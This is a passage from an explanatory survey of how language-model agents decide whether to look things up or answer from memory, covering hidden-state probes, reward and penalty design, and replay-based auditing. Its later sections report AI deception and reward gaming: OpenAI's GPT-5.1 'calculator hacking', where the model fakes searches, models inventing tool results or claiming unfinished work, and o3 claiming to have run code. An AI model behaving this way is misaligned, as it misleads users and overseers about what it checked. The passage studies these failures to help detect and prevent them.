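| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 69.7% | 3,708 | 2,381 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 88.3% | 4,377 | 2,871 |

On average, calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. The method removed 0.66 calls per easy task and 0.24 per hard task, so it was more selective than the prompt. But the average accuracy loss was small only because a large gain for one Llama model offset a large loss for the other.

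The probe may have contributed little to that gain. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 88.3% and 89.2% and made around 2,900 calls at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it hardly mattered which of the two sentences began the reply. When Sun and colleagues forced the choice by starting the tool call or the final answer for the model, the number of calls did depend on the probe, but accuracy never rose above 79.0%, lower than with no intervention.

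The method can also add needed calls that a model was failing to make. On the chained tasks, Llama 3.1 8B made 35% more calls at its best threshold, and its accuracy rose from 40.2% to 60.2%.

Sun and colleagues also tried the method with Qwen3-4B on public sets of factual questions. On one set of 250 questions, searches fell from 670 to 297 and accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%, a gain that could be due to chance. Oddly, a prompt stating that tool use was mandatory cut searches to 312, with 36.0% accuracy, so most of the saving evidently didn't require a probe.

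Asking the model also works fairly well. In another comparison, Sun and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve each task without tools, and used the probability it gave to "No" in place of the probe's output. At about 0.76 tool calls per task, this method scored 87.1% and the probe scored 90.4%. The model's reply contained much of the information about whether it needed a tool, though less than its hidden states did.

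### Why usefulness is harder to predict than need

Wu and colleagues trained small neural networks on the last-layer hidden states of six open models. Some networks predicted whether the model needed help, and others predicted whether a search would improve its answer. The need predictors did better than most models' own statements about whether they needed help. Their AUROC was still well below the When2Tool figures, at 0.55 to 0.80 when the models described names and 0.54 to 0.67 on questions from real users. On short factual questions it ranged from 0.50 to 0.88.

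Predictions of usefulness were less reliable than predictions of need, with a lower AUROC in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and search task. The model computes these hidden states before it searches, so they can't contain the search results, which largely determine how useful the search is. Suppose a model has learned nothing about two musicians, one with a detailed official biography online and the other with only a few song listings. Its hidden states may look much the same for both, but a search will help far more with the first. Wu and colleagues tried adding a description of the tool to the prompt, but a description of web search would be the same for both musicians, and adding it didn't consistently help.

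Luck makes the prediction harder still, because chance variation in either answer, with the tool or without it, changes the measured benefit.

A predictor of need can therefore make a model search when searching lowers its score. On real users' questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.57 when it decided for itself whether to search and 0.50 when the predictor decided. The predictor had it search on 68% of the questions instead of 38%, and searching tended to lower its score on that task. On names, where search usually helps, the predictor raised its score from 0.72 to 0.76. That matched the score for searching every time, with 28% fewer searches.

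Predicted need was also a fairly good guide to which names to search when the number of searches was limited. With at most 200 searches for the 500 names, Gemma 3 scored 0.67 when it chose for itself and 0.71 when it used the predictor. Developers need access to the hidden states to use this approach, so it isn't available to those who use a closed model such as GPT-5.5 through its maker's service.

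### Knowledge or the look of the question

The hard tasks in When2Tool contain trillion-sized numbers, invented names or long programs, so a probe could score well by recognising these features without any information about what the particular model can do. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that is weak on history but has learned about Abraham Lincoln. A probe that has detected only the general weakness will wrongly predict that the model will fail on a question about Lincoln.

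Sun and colleagues tested this in part by training another probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, with no information about which tasks the model had failed. At about 0.46 calls per task, Qwen3-4B scored 82.2% with the difficulty probe and 84.8% with the original. Information about the model's own failures seems to add a little, though they acknowledge that they haven't ruled out surface cues. They also trained probes on three of the five single-step environments for each reason, and these did about as well as the full probes. However, they tested these probes on all five environments, including the three used in training.

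In a harder test on six public question sets, without retraining, the When2Tool probe's AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80. Some of the signal carries over to questions that look quite different, but a probe at that level makes many mistakes.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends a stricter control, in which researchers train a second classifier on visible features of the prompt, such as its length, subject, keywords and any year it mentions, and count as internal information only what the hidden-state probe adds. According to the paper, most probing studies omit this control. The problem also affects probes applied to finished answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a classifier using ten features of the visible answer did as well as hidden-state probes or better. The same paper found some concealed information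 in a task designed to exclude such clues, where the model had to judge a proposed end point for an ant's short walk on a grid. The probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. The difference almost disappeared on longer walks.

Wu and colleagues have some evidence that hidden states contain information beyond the question's wording. They trained a separate language model, T5-large, to predict from the question's text alone whether a search was needed. Using its predictions to choose which names GPT-OSS-120B searched for gave a score of 0.71 with 348 searches, roughly what choosing that many names at random would give. The hidden-state predictor reached 0.78 with 351 searches. T5 had therefore learned nothing useful from the wording, but it is a much smaller model and may never have learned which names are obscure. A better test would predict GPT-OSS-120B's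 failures from the hidden states of another large model. If that worked equally well, the hidden-state predictor would be detecting how obscure a name is in general, not what GPT-OSS-120B in particular has learned.

A probe that detects only difficulty may be good enough for saving money on lookups. It would be least reliable on questions that look easy but aren't, such as the port question. Before the agent opens the configuration file, its hidden states can't contain the fact that somebody changed the port to 9090, unless something in the conversation reveals it. At best, a probe could estimate how often projects like this one depart from the default. The invented treaties in When2Tool resemble environment state because the answer exists only in a database, but their unfamiliar names are a clue that the model can't answer from memory. A probe trained on them would probably treat a question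 about a web service's port as one that the model can answer from memory.

### Information that does not reach the decision

Even if a model's hidden states contain information about whether it needs a tool, the model may not be able to use it. Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. In most cases where the model's action didn't match its need, the first probe had predicted the need correctly. At the last layer, where the model selects its next token, the two probes' weights pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowing and doing.

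The directions add less evidence than they seem to, because the models' calls had little to do with their needs. A probe that predicts calls would therefore be expected to use different information from one that predicts need. Need was also harder to detect in factual questions than in arithmetic, where longer expressions are visibly harder.

Saying that a model "knows" what a probe finds also overstates the evidence. A doctor who has studied hundreds of labelled samples may be able to detect an illness from somebody's handwriting, but that doesn't mean the writer knows about the illness. The probe, like the doctor, learned from cases with known outcomes. It proved difficult to use such outcomes to improve the model's own decisions. After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples based on its own successes and failures, it still made about one call per task.

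It is easier to act on the probe from outside the model. Cheng and colleagues forced a tool call when their probe predicted that the model needed one and blocked the call otherwise. For Qwen3-8B, this reduced mismatches between needing a tool and calling one from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar gap in a setting without lookups. The model gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid, and it received the full grid as text at every step. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still chose to walk into it. These examples show that a model can give the right information when asked and still not act on it, but they don't show how often this happens.

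Okcu and colleagues measured the gap over 3,194 steps, using probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door. They inferred from its moves how much it valued each situation, then calculated how much expected value each move lost compared with the best move under those beliefs. The loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, even though the probes became worse at locating the model on the grid. The 0.467 figure is doubtful because the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning, and guessing among four moves would predict 25%.

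Interventions by Okcu and colleagues give clearer evidence that information readable from a model's hidden states need not control its behaviour. From one set of hidden states, they could predict fairly well how settled the model's choice of move was. But when they altered those states to favour a particular move, the model made that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as after a random change. Adding a sentence to the model's reasoning that called its second-choice move correct worked far better. This changed the choice every time when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 95%. The result may help explain why Probe&Prefill can work by adding a sentence.

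Other changes to hidden states do control tool calls. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the average hidden state for prompts where a model was least likely to call a tool from the average for prompts where it was most likely to. Adding or subtracting multiples of this difference moved the call rate from zero to at least 82% in all five models tested. On questions about obscure subjects, Qwen3-4B almost never searched by default and was right 29% of the time. With steering, it made about 1.1 searches per question and was right 56% of the time.

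Without steering, Qwen3-4B's tendency to search hardly varied with how obscure the subject was. With steering, the added searches were mainly for obscure subjects, so information about obscurity can influence the decision to search. It's less clear that a single internal mechanism controls all tool calls. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), steering also controlled calls in five models, but different tools involved largely different features of the hidden states.

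A model's internal states can indicate a likely error without indicating how to correct it. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), researchers interrupted reasoning models with questions and found that the resulting change in hidden states partly predicted whether the model was right. The interruptions didn't consistently improve the answers, and interrupting at uncertain points also made models doubt correct reasoning. Unlike this kind of self-questioning, a lookup can supply a fact that the model doesn't have.

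## How training rewards teach models to look or to guess

How readily a model looks things up depends largely on which choices earned reward in training. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each lookup deducts a call penalty α. Answering from memory then earns p_mem on average, and looking once earns p_look − α. Training therefore favours a lookup only when:

p_look − p_mem > α

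In the port example, p_look is 0.95 and p_mem is 0.8. If α is 0.1, looking earns 0.85, more than the 0.80 for answering from memory, so the model learns to open the file. If α is 0.2, looking earns only 0.75, so the model learns to say "8080" without opening the file.

The penalty α corresponds to c/L in the basic rule, so setting it to 0.2 treats an error as only five times as bad as a lookup. For a one-cent lookup and a $20 error, α would be 0.0005. Training with a single fixed α also doesn't reward a model for looking more carefully when an error would be expensive.

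Some developers multiply the reward instead of subtracting from it. If a right answer after a lookup loses a share s of its reward, looking earns more on average than guessing when (1 − s) × p_look > p_mem. Ding and colleagues use this discount, with γ equal to 1 − s. In the port example it gives nearly the same results as subtracting, but the two forms differ more on hard questions. Suppose memory is right 5% of the time and a search is right 20% of the time. Subtracting a penalty of 0.2 reduces the value of searching to zero, so the model learns to guess, whereas a 20% cut leaves searching worth 0.16, so the model learns to search.

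### How training compares attempts

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close relative. GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same question, often eight or sixteen, and gives each one a score:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If all eight attempts include a lookup, comparing them can't show that memory would have been enough, so a penalty can't teach the model to skip its first lookup.

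Dividing by the standard deviation can also give a tiny penalty a large effect. Suppose four attempts look the port up, four answer from memory, and all eight are right. The attempts from memory score +1 and the others −1, whether α is 0.1 or 0.001. With the port example's probabilities, all eight attempts are right about a third of the time. When one answer from memory is wrong, the scores push the model towards looking, but less than half as strongly. Averaged over every possible result, even a tiny penalty pushes the model towards guessing, although looking earns almost 0.15 more reward on average. The simple threshold is correct for a model that maximises its average reward, but this version of GRPO can teach guessing well below it. Some variants avoid the problem by leaving out the division or skipping questions that every attempt answered correctly.

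### Why rewarding only the outcome leads to more calls

Under an outcome-only reward, α is zero, so a lookup increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a right answer at all. Zeng and colleagues saw this effect when they trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The 7B (7-billion-parameter) model's calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem on competition problems held out for validation, and the 3B model's calls rose even faster.

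The extra calls came with much better answers. On one year's competition problems, the 7B model's score rose from 10.4% to 40.0% after fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. To find out how many of these calls were necessary, Zeng and colleagues continued the training with a reward that deducted 0.05 per call from the reward for a right answer and gave −1 for a wrong one. On three test sets, the 7B model's average number of calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7, and the 32B model's fell from 2.8 to 1.1. Average accuracy dropped by about one point for the 7B model and rose by slightly less than a point for the 32B model.

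Most of the calls were therefore unnecessary, though perhaps not all. The 7B model's score on one competition set fell from 40.0% to 35.8%, a drop of little more than one problem out of 30, which could be chance.

Zeng and colleagues also tried training on pairs of responses to the same problem, in which the preferred response used few or no tool calls and the other used many. On a set of mostly easy problems, ReTool-32B, a model already trained to use tools, made 82.8% fewer calls after this training, and its accuracy rose by 3%. On the hardest set, its calls fell much less, from 3.1 to 2.5, as one would want. Qwen3-8B's accuracy also rose on average, but on one competition set it fell from 43.3% to 33.3%.

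In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with an outcome-only reward, and by step 50 it searched on nearly every question. Towards the end of training, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence to answer.

### What happens when developers penalise search

In *MMSearch-R1*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model to answer questions about images, such as who designed the aircraft in a photograph. The model could search the web by image and by text, up to twice per question. Searching reduced the reward for a right answer by the same amount whether the model searched once or twice.

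They also balanced the training questions. A preliminary model attempted each question eight times, and they counted a question as not needing a search if any attempt succeeded without one. The final set had about 3,400 questions that needed a search and 1,600 that didn't. When they removed either the penalty or the balancing, the search rate quickly rose to almost 100%. With both in place, the model made 67% of the searches it was allowed and averaged 54.6% on five test sets. The untrained model scored 51.6% when it had to make both searches every time.

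Balancing the mix of training questions probably matters because a model that always searches loses reward only on questions it could have answered from memory. If the penalty is a 10% cut and a third of the questions are of this kind, the model loses about 0.03 per question on average. With fewer such questions, it has even less incentive to learn when not to search.

In *ProMMSearchAgent*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a 10% cut of this kind with other rewards on the same base model. The averages over five test sets are below. The "need label" marks whether the base model could answer the question without tools in any of eight attempts.

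| Training reward | Questions with a tool call | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 81.7% | 26.0% |
| Outcome only | 99.8% | 52.6% |
| Outcome, cut by 10% after any call | 81.9% | 47.7% |
| Outcome, plus a bonus for any call | 99.6% | 48.8% |
| Outcome, plus a bonus for matching the need label | 88.8% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a larger bonus | 89.1% | 49.5% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the penalty made the model "tool-shy". On LiveVQA, whose questions are about recent news images, the penalised model used a tool for 88.4% of questions and scored 29.1%. The model trained on need labels used a tool for 94.0% and scored 32.5%.

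The penalty reduced search on questions that needed it, but that can't explain all of the lost accuracy. On two of the five test sets, accuracy fell by more than tool use did. On one of them, tool use fell by 5.5 points and accuracy by 7.0, so the penalised model must also have done worse on some questions where it did search. In the last row of the table, enlarging the bonus lowered accuracy by 3.3 points while tool use hardly changed, so some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

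The outcome-only model was as accurate as the one trained on need labels. The labels saved a tool call on about one question in nine, but they didn't produce better answers. Rewarding any call at all was worse, since it raised tool use to almost 100% without helping accuracy. (OpenAI once rewarded web-tool use by accident.)

Yan and colleagues call the penalty contradictory because it lowers the reward for a search that the model had to make. Under GRPO, this reduction has no direct effect if every right answer to a question needed a search, because they all lose the same tenth of their reward and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it out. The harm more likely comes from questions that the model can sometimes answer from memory. The model learns to search less on those, and then also searches less on questions that look similar.

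Tang and colleagues saw a more drastic failure with a fixed penalty on search calls. Searches dropped sharply, accuracy stayed below that of outcome-only training, and training collapsed around step 250. They also found that the right amount of search changes during training. The share of questions their model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

### Other pressures towards guessing

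Call penalties are the best-tested way in which training can discourage lookups. The evidence for four other pressures is thinner.

A limit on turns or tokens can cut off a long search before the model answers, so the attempt earns no reward and an early guess looks better by comparison. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, found that doubling a search agent's context from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens raised the share of attempts with a valid answer from 67.0% to 99.9%, which confirms that limits cut off many searches. The claim that models respond by learning to guess is still only an argument.

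When a model can answer its training questions from memory, searching earns it no extra reward, and lowers its reward if there is a call penalty. The balancing experiment in *MMSearch-R1* supports this indirectly, since the mix of questions strongly affected how much the model searched.

If a wrong answer earns at least as much as abstaining, guessing is never worse than admitting ignorance. This scoring also makes lookups less valuable. Suppose a wrong answer earned −1 instead of 0. In the port example, answering from memory would earn 0.6 and looking would earn 0.9 − α, so the model would learn to look even with α at 0.2. None of these experiments tested this prediction by varying only the penalty for wrong answers. Benchmarks can also score wrong answers below abstentions.

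Finally, a grader may accept a plausible claim without checking it. If a grading model has no access to the project, the claim "the service listens on port 8080" earns full reward whether or not it is true. For training purposes p_mem is then 1, and opening the file can only reduce the reward. This argument is also untested so far. The search experiments here compared answers with known correct ones, so they couldn't show the effect.

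### Penalties that depend on the question

Several changes to the reward try to reduce wasted lookups without discouraging useful ones. Most of them don't penalise searches when the final answer is wrong. If a wrong answer after three searches earned less than a wrong guess, a model facing a hard question would learn to guess without searching. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) also recommends making extra rewards depend on a right answer, after a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

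Tang and colleagues have the model attempt each training question both with and without search, and repeat this as the model improves. If N is the number of searches in an attempt, a fully right answer earns its normal reward plus one of these terms:

- −α × N, if at least two of the attempts without search were right
- −α × max(0, N − N_min), if no attempt without search was right but at least one with search was, where N_min is the fewest searches in a right attempt
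- 0, if the attempts don't settle whether the question needs a search

They switch these terms on only after the model has learned to search well under an accuracy reward. When they applied the terms from the start, a 3B model's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%. When they judged each question only once, before training, accuracy fell to 42.8%.

The full method averaged 1.13 searches per question on seven test sets, compared with 1.89 for HiPRAG, the most accurate competing method, which scored 43.6%. A 7B version made fewer than half as many searches as HiPRAG and scored 48.7%, compared with HiPRAG's 49.8%. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, however, both sizes scored 8 to 9 points below HiPRAG. The 7B model also searched on 46% of the questions that it could answer from memory.

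Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, use a smooth penalty on calls beyond the fewest that have ever been enough. For a question that the model has answered correctly with n calls at some point in training, a right answer with m calls earns its accuracy reward plus a weighted bonus:

e^(−λ × max(0, m − n))

The bonus is 1 when m is no greater than n and shrinks with each further call, at a rate set by λ. A wrong answer gets no bonus. The model made 39.6% fewer searches than ReSearch, a comparable agent trained mainly for accuracy, and scored about as well. The penalty may not fully explain this result, because Lan and colleagues also put written advice from past attempts into the training prompts.

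A single lucky guess can spoil this method, because it permanently sets n to zero for that question, and every later search then reduces the bonus. Even if a guess is right only 5% of the time, there is a one-in-three chance that at least one of eight guesses will be right. Tang and colleagues' rule is less vulnerable to lucky guesses because it requires two right answers from memory and repeats the test.

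Nong and colleagues had the opposite aim. Their search engine was so sensitive to wording that an agent might need dozens of attempts to find a fact, and an accuracy reward alone gave it little reason to persist. They therefore pay for effort. If R_acc is the accuracy reward (at most 0.9) and N is the number of tool calls, the bonus is:

min(0.005 × N, 0.15) × R_acc

The bonus grows with the number of calls, up to 30, and is zero for a wrong answer. It also rewards calls that contributed nothing, so a separate penalty discourages repetition. The 9B model improved from 51.1% to 59.8% on one test of deep search and by 2 to 4 points on two others. These gains also reflect the longer context and a method for removing old search results, so we can't tell how much the bonus helped.

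### The same question under each reward

The table compares average rewards for the port question, which the model answers correctly 80% of the time from memory and 95% of the time after one lookup. The last column is for a harder question that the model never answers correctly from memory. That question takes at least three lookups, and three succeed half the time.

To make the rewards comparable, every penalty lowers the reward for a right answer after one unneeded lookup from 1 to 0.8. For *LightSearcher*, this means weighting accuracy at 0.6 and the bonus at 0.4, and halving the bonus with each extra call. The need-label and effort rewards keep their published settings.

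| Reward | Port: answer from memory | Port: look once | Harder question: look three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 off per lookup | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.10 |
| 20% cut after any lookup | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Bonus for matching the need label | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Penalty adjusted to whether memory suffices | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Penalty beyond the fewest calls | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
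| Capped bonus for effort | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.46 |

On the harder question, guessing earns nothing (or 0.10 under the need-label reward, for correct formatting). Only the fixed penalty makes searching worse than guessing there. The adjusted penalties fix that problem, but they still favour guessing on the port question. An answer that is right 80% of the time counts as something the model can do without looking, so these penalties discourage the lookup that would prevent most of the remaining errors. That is sensible if an error is only five times as bad as a lookup, but not if the error wastes twenty minutes of a developer's time.

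### Using a search request as a way to abstain

In *Pay-Per-Search Models are Abstention Models*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) reward a model for accuracy and penalize it for searching, which gives it a reason to search only when its memory is weak. They can then remove the search tool and treat any attempt to search as "I don't know". This teaches the model to abstain without anyone having to work out beforehand which questions it can answer.

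The method improved accuracy on questions that need several facts by 7.6% over earlier ways of training models to search efficiently. It also distinguished questions the model could answer from ones it couldn't, much as methods designed for abstention do.

The search penalty, α, determines how readily the model abstains in this way. If a search would be right 95% of the time and α is 0.2, the model should search, and so abstain, when its memory is less than 75% reliable. If α is 0.01, that threshold rises to 94%. The method could fail when search is also unlikely to find the fact. If memory is right 10% of the time and a search only 15%, the improvement is smaller than the 0.2 penalty, so the model should guess. A search request therefore reflects an estimate that searching will help, which is different from an estimate that the model's memory is unreliable.

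*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) warns that rewarding abstention directly may lead a model to "lazy refusal", because refusing is easier than a search with many steps. Its remedy is to estimate the chance p that an earlier version of the model answers a question correctly, and to set the reward for refusing at 1 − p^γ. If p is 0.25, the reward is 0.75 when γ is 1 but only 0.5 when γ is 0.5, so the lower γ gives the model more reason to search. The reward falls further if the model refuses too often across a batch of questions.

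### Learning what one knows by working in a group

In *Don't lie to your friends*, Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, by having copies of it work together. One copy, which had no tools, passed each question to two helpers. One helper could search Wikipedia and the other PubMed, a database of medical papers. Each helper could answer confidently, answer with a hedge, or search first. The first copy then chose a final answer. The whole group earned a score for accuracy minus a small penalty δ for each search.

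Although this reward doesn't directly measure confidence, it gives helpers a reason to hedge when they are unsure, because a confident wrong answer can mislead the first copy and lower everyone's reward. To avoid learning from lucky guesses, Eisenstein and colleagues ran each question 32 times and grouped the runs by the actions taken. They picked the sequence of actions with the highest average reward and trained on the best run that used it.

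They also analysed a simplified game with two helpers. If one has a much better source than the other, there is a single stable outcome: the better-placed helper searches when its accuracy exceeds that of a guess by more than δ, the same rule as for call penalties, and the other guesses. If both sources are useful and nearly equally good, either helper might end up searching, so a search no longer shows which one has the better source.

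After training, the model was tested alone with one search tool. Accuracy here is a score from 0 to 1 that measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Tool and questions | Searches before | Searches after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, less popular PopQA subjects | 99.5% | 48.0% | 0.338 | 0.321 |
| PubMed, less popular PopQA subjects | 97.7% | 19.1% | 0.112 | 0.235 |
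| Wikipedia, medical questions | 97.2% | 18.2% | 0.423 | 0.538 |
| Wikipedia, EntityQuestions | 99.4% | 36.2% | 0.521 | 0.434 |

The model gained most when it stopped searching the wrong source. With the right source, it made half as many searches on PopQA and lost a little accuracy. But on EntityQuestions, a set of questions about obscure subjects that it hadn't trained on, it searched too little and lost almost nine points. Eisenstein and colleagues had set the penalty, δ, low to break ties between equally good answers, so even a small penalty can be followed by many missed lookups on unfamiliar questions.

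The version trained directly on which action to take did worse on that set. It searched on only 13.1% of the questions and scored 0.373.

### From public questions to files and databases

Almost all of these experiments use public facts or mathematics. Tang and colleagues didn't test structured databases, and Eisenstein and colleagues tested only short factual questions with one model. Some evidence suggests that a search habit carries over from one search engine to another. Yan and colleagues trained their agent on a local copy of Wikipedia and then let it use Google. After one round of training, it scored within two points of an agent trained on live Google results. Moving from search to reading configuration files is a much larger change.

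The reward should have the same general effect on coding agents, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on the tool. But a penalty that suits web searches would be far too high for file reads, which cost about a cent and nearly always settle the question. In Xu and colleagues' bug-fixing experiments, extra reading even reduced the total number of tokens. A developer training a coding agent could reasonably drop the penalty for file reads and keep it for slow or expensive lookups, such as running the full test suite.

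Methods that first test whether the model needs a lookup have a further problem with environment state. Suppose 90 of 100 training projects use port 8080 and the model always guesses 8080. Tang and colleagues' rule treats those 90 as questions the model can answer from memory, and penalizes it for opening the file that sets the port. The rule treats the other 10 as needing a lookup. But the model can't tell the two groups apart until it opens the file, so it can't learn to open it only for those 10. If α is 0.2 and the files always give the right answer, reading every time earns an average reward of 0.82, while guessing earns 0.90. The model therefore learns to guess 8080, and will be wrong about every project that uses a different port.

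To avoid this, a developer could measure the need for lookups across groups of similar projects instead of one project at a time, and set the penalty according to how much harm an error would do in use. In this example, reading the file is worthwhile whenever an error is more than ten times as bad as the lookup.

The reward also has to cover the claims the agent makes while doing a task. Coding agents often train on tasks where automated tests decide the reward. If the agent fixes a bug and adds in its summary that the service listens on port 8080, the tests will pass whether or not that is true. Training then gives the agent a reason to open the files that affect the fix, but no reason to check the other things it tells the user.

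## What has been seen in deployed systems

Training can also reward a model for lookups that check nothing. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.1 Thinking, which it released in November 2025, a bug rewarded superficial use of the web tool. The model learned to use the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking".

Suppose a user asks how many dollars 240 euros will buy today. A model with this habit might recall an exchange rate of 1.08, send "240 × 1.08" to the web tool and answer $259.20. The tool call is real and the arithmetic is correct, but the rate came from memory and may be months old. A user who thinks the model looked up the rate is less likely to check it.

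### Finding the habit by replaying conversations

OpenAI can look for habits like this before a release by replaying real conversations with the new model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. A grading model checks the replies for 20 known kinds of bad behaviour, and a separate automated audit looks for new kinds. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way to see how accurately the simulation predicted the model's behaviour.

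After GPT-5.1 came out, Williams and colleagues found that a replay of this kind would have exposed calculator hacking before the release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour they know of in ChatGPT across the GPT-5 releases they studied. The audit has therefore had only one chance to find something new, and because that behaviour was fairly common, the audit might still miss a rarer one.

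Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used GPT-5.1 to replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The model used search as a calculator about as often as it had in ChatGPT. The people in those conversations were talking to much older models, so the habit evidently came from GPT-5.1 rather than from anything particular to its users. Outside researchers could perhaps have found it too, although, unlike them, OpenAI's graders could read the model's private reasoning.

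Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the releases covered by OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on GPT-5.2, reports that 7.7% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's replies in ordinary traffic were deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, compared with 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. If less calculator hacking explained the whole fall, it would have made up about four-fifths of GPT-5.1's deceptive replies. This is only a rough estimate, because other kinds of deception probably changed as well.

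OpenAI has tracked the habit since then, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The table gives some of the rates that Williams and colleagues measured, per 100,000 replies. They made their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the real results.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
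|---|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished work that was not done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |

Calculator hacking tripled between the two models but remained rare. The forecast for it was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the replay differed from the real service. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports no calculator hacking when OpenAI replayed conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had improved the replay by then, but this forecast of zero is still weak evidence because the earlier forecast missed most of the cases. A count from real conversations with GPT-5.6 would be more convincing.

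False statements about tools also tripled, and here the forecast was close. They occurred in 206.8 of every 100,000 replies, or about one in 480. The rate is probably higher among replies that need a tool, because the total includes many conversations where the model had no reason to look anything up. If only one reply in ten needed a tool and all the false statements were in those replies, the rate among them would be about one in 48. Small differences in the table mean little, because a single model's rates often varied more from week to week than they differed between models.

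These counts leave out conversations with attached files and all work in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they provide little information about environment state. Replaying a coding agent's work is harder because if the new model opens a configuration file, the file should be as it was during the original work. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage the researchers want to predict.

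Williams and colleagues dealt with this by having another model imitate the tools. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. A judging model then tried to tell the simulated sessions from real ones. The judging model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost as often as if it had guessed. When the imitating model had none of these aids, the rate was 11.6%.

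### Rewarding a check and rewarding its appearance

The bug in GPT-5.1's training rewarded the model for appearing to check facts. Rewarding a model for using the web tool is easy, because the log records each call. But a call that looks up today's exchange rate and a call that only does a multiplication both count. The multiplication is also easier for the model, because it returns one number, while a search returns pages that the model has to read and compare. Training with such a reward will tend to favour the multiplication.

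To reward the check itself, a developer has to reward the agent only when it makes the tool call that verifies its claim. In the port example, the agent would earn the reward only if it opened the file that sets the port before stating the number, and if the number matched the file. Somebody therefore has to know which file contains the answer for every training task.

Even this reward can go to an agent that doesn't really check. The agent could decide on 8080, open the file as a formality and ignore what it contains. In a project that does use 8080, the number would match and the agent would earn the full reward. Only projects with other port numbers would expose the habit, so the training tasks need to include plenty of them. (ECLoop's gate has a similar weakness.)

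An answer that falsely appears checked can also do more harm than a plain guess, because the user is less likely to doubt it. If the agent guesses the wrong port and the developer thinks it read the port from the file, the developer may spend an hour looking for the fault in the firewall. A warning reduces the harm from a wrong answer by making the user more careful.

### Claims of checks that never happened

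Calculator hacking involved a real tool call, but models have also reported actions they never took. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about an OpenAI model that often said it had run code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation the model said it had run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer.

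Agents now usually have real tools, but the tools can fail. For the GPT-5.2 safety report, OpenAI gave models questions that required browsing and made every browsing call return an error. GPT-5.1 Thinking answered deceptively in 9.4% of cases and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 9.1%. Deception fell sharply in ordinary traffic, but evidently not when tools were broken.

In another test, OpenAI took questions about charts, removed the images and measured how often the models attempted an answer anyway. The results depended heavily on whether the prompt required a strict format, such as a single integer.

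| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chart, strict format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing chart, lenient format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Browsing tool returns only errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

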